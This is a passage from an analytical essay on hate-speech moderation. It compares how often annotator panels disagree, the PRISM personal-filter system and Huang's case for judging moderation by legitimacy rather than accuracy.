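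These figures probably exaggerate national differences, because panels of five often disagree by chance. The researchers also formed random pairs of panels from all 25 annotators of each post, regardless of nationality. On average, two countries agreed on 78.8 per cent of posts, which was 2.58 standard deviations below the average for the random pairs. With 1,580 posts, a standard deviation is at most about one percentage point, so the random pairs must have agreed on no more than about 82 per cent. Nationality therefore reduced agreement by at most about three points on average, though by more for Singapore and South Africa. Even panels of mixed nationality disagreed on nearly a fifth of the posts. A platform that uses such small panels will get many labels that another randomly chosen panel would reverse.

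National majorities may also be poor judges of hostility towards their own minorities. One post complained that Malays had a sickening "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British panels labelled it hateful, but the panel from Singapore, where Malays are a minority, did not. The votes alone don't show whether the Singaporeans understood the remark better or were more used to prejudice against Malays.

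Jury learning is also limited because its jurors are predictions based on past labels. Real jurors can hear an argument and change their minds, as Gallie's spectator did when he saw the other team bowl brilliantly.

### A filter for each reader

If people react differently to the same post, perhaps nobody needs to set a common standard. One user could hide "Send them all back" and another could read it, without either imposing a view on the other.

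Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues built a system of this kind, called PRISM, in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026). Language models score each post on dimensions such as insult, dehumanisation and violence, and the system keeps a separate threshold for each reader on each dimension. It lowers thresholds when a reader hides a post and raises them when she leaves up a post harsher than the system predicted she would tolerate.

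The system therefore infers readers' settings from their ratings, sometimes oddly, so readers don't exactly choose them. Suppose a reader's threshold for violence is 0.50, and for her fiftieth rating she hides an insulting post that scores 0.05 for violence. At that stage each new rating has a weight of 0.2, so her violence threshold falls to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41, although violence had nothing to do with her choice. Her insult threshold doesn't move if the post's insult score was already above it.

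Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,702 judgements by 100 annotators. Its macro F1 score was 81.5 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for a single filter applied to everyone. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the two results. PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that individual annotators had found hateful, but it also flagged 311 of the 950 they had found neutral. This amounts to hiding about a third of what these people considered acceptable, which is more than the occasional over-filtering the paper describes.

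The comparison may also overstate how well PRISM performs. Each annotator had rated only 10 to 25 comments, and the test used an average of 17 per annotator, so it probably included ratings that had helped build the profiles. But in a separate experiment that held some ratings back, PRISM still outperformed the universal filter after learning from only two ratings per person. Personal filters therefore seem to match individual reactions better than a common filter does.

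A filter matched to one reader's reactions doesn't protect other people. Suppose a post names a Syrian family and their street, and urges the neighbours to drive them out. If the family's filters hide it, the neighbours can still read it, and the family may lose a warning. The same problem can arise without a threat. On Waldron's account, A doesn't protect Syrians' standing when she hides "Send them all back" from herself, because everyone else can still see it. Personal filters protect even less against extremist recruitment, because the readers most open to it are the least likely to hide it.

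Personal filters are better suited to offence than to hate speech. Gajewska and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that personal control could shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the victims of hate speech, and they want the platform to enforce a baseline standard for everyone. A baseline is sensible, but A and B will still disagree about whether it covers demands for expulsion.

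### Legitimacy as well as accuracy

None of these answers produces a standard that everyone has to accept as correct. The legal scholar Tao Huang therefore argued in *Content moderation by LLM: From accuracy to legitimacy* (2025) that a moderation system should be judged mainly by its legitimacy rather than its accuracy. Legitimacy here means that people have good reason to accept a platform's authority over what they may say.

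Huang thinks a platform should handle easy cases accurately, quickly and transparently. In hard cases, where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, he thinks it matters more that the platform justifies its decision and lets users take part. He expects language models to help by picking out the hard cases, gathering context for human reviewers, drafting explanations and answering users' questions.

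A platform should therefore publish its reasons, hear appeals and revise its rules. Suppose B appeals after a platform removes his comment "Send them all back". He might say that "them" referred to faulty phones, in which case the reviewer can restore the comment without changing the rule. Or he might admit that he meant Syrians and argue that the rule should allow demands for expulsion. If reviewers consider only the first kind of complaint, they can correct mistakes, but users cannot challenge the rule itself. To be legitimate in Huang's sense, the platform would also need to consider the second kind, for example by collecting such objections and answering them whenever it reviews the policy.

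A decision can fail this criterion even when the classifier is accurate. Even if Meta's classifiers had matched its new policy perfectly in January 2025, the Oversight Board's complaints about haste and the missing assessment of human rights effects would still stand. Those complaints don't depend on whether the new rule was too permissive, so people who liked the rule could share them.

If the rate that Tonneau and colleagues estimated held for all 375 million tweets in their one-day collection, about a million would have been hateful. People can't write careful reasons for decisions on that scale. Language models could, but if a plausible explanation had no influence on the decision, it gives the user little to appeal against. People who disagree about what is hateful also disagree about which cases are easy and which are hard. A model that applies A's view may treat every demand for expulsion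 as an easy case, and B's objection would then never get the fuller hearing.

A deeper objection is that a fair procedure can produce a wrong standard. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that segregated railway carriages. Homer Plessy had taken his case through the courts, and the judges published their reasons, along with a dissent. A defender of the legitimacy criterion can rightly answer that the wider procedure was unfair, because Southern states were excluding Black citizens from voting and from juries. But a platform could consult every group, publish its reasons, hear every appeal, and still adopt a rule that leaves a minority exposed to abuse. The possibility of revision helps somewhat, but revision can be slow. After *Plessy*, the Supreme Court took 58 years to reject segregation in public schools.

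This objection would be decisive if legitimacy were meant to show which conception of hate speech is best. Legitimacy more plausibly explains why people should go along with a decision they think is mistaken. Someone who loses a fair election can accept the winner's right to govern and still argue that the voters chose badly. Similarly, B could accept that the platform was entitled to ban demands for expulsion, stop posting them there, and still argue that the ban relies on a mistaken conception of hate speech.

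People can also dispute what makes a procedure fair. Syrians who don't use the platform might reasonably want a say in a rule about posts that attack them, while the platform might think that only its users should decide. But people who disagree about hate speech often agree that some procedures are unfair. A and B can both object to a secret rule that nobody can appeal, even though they disagree about what should replace it.
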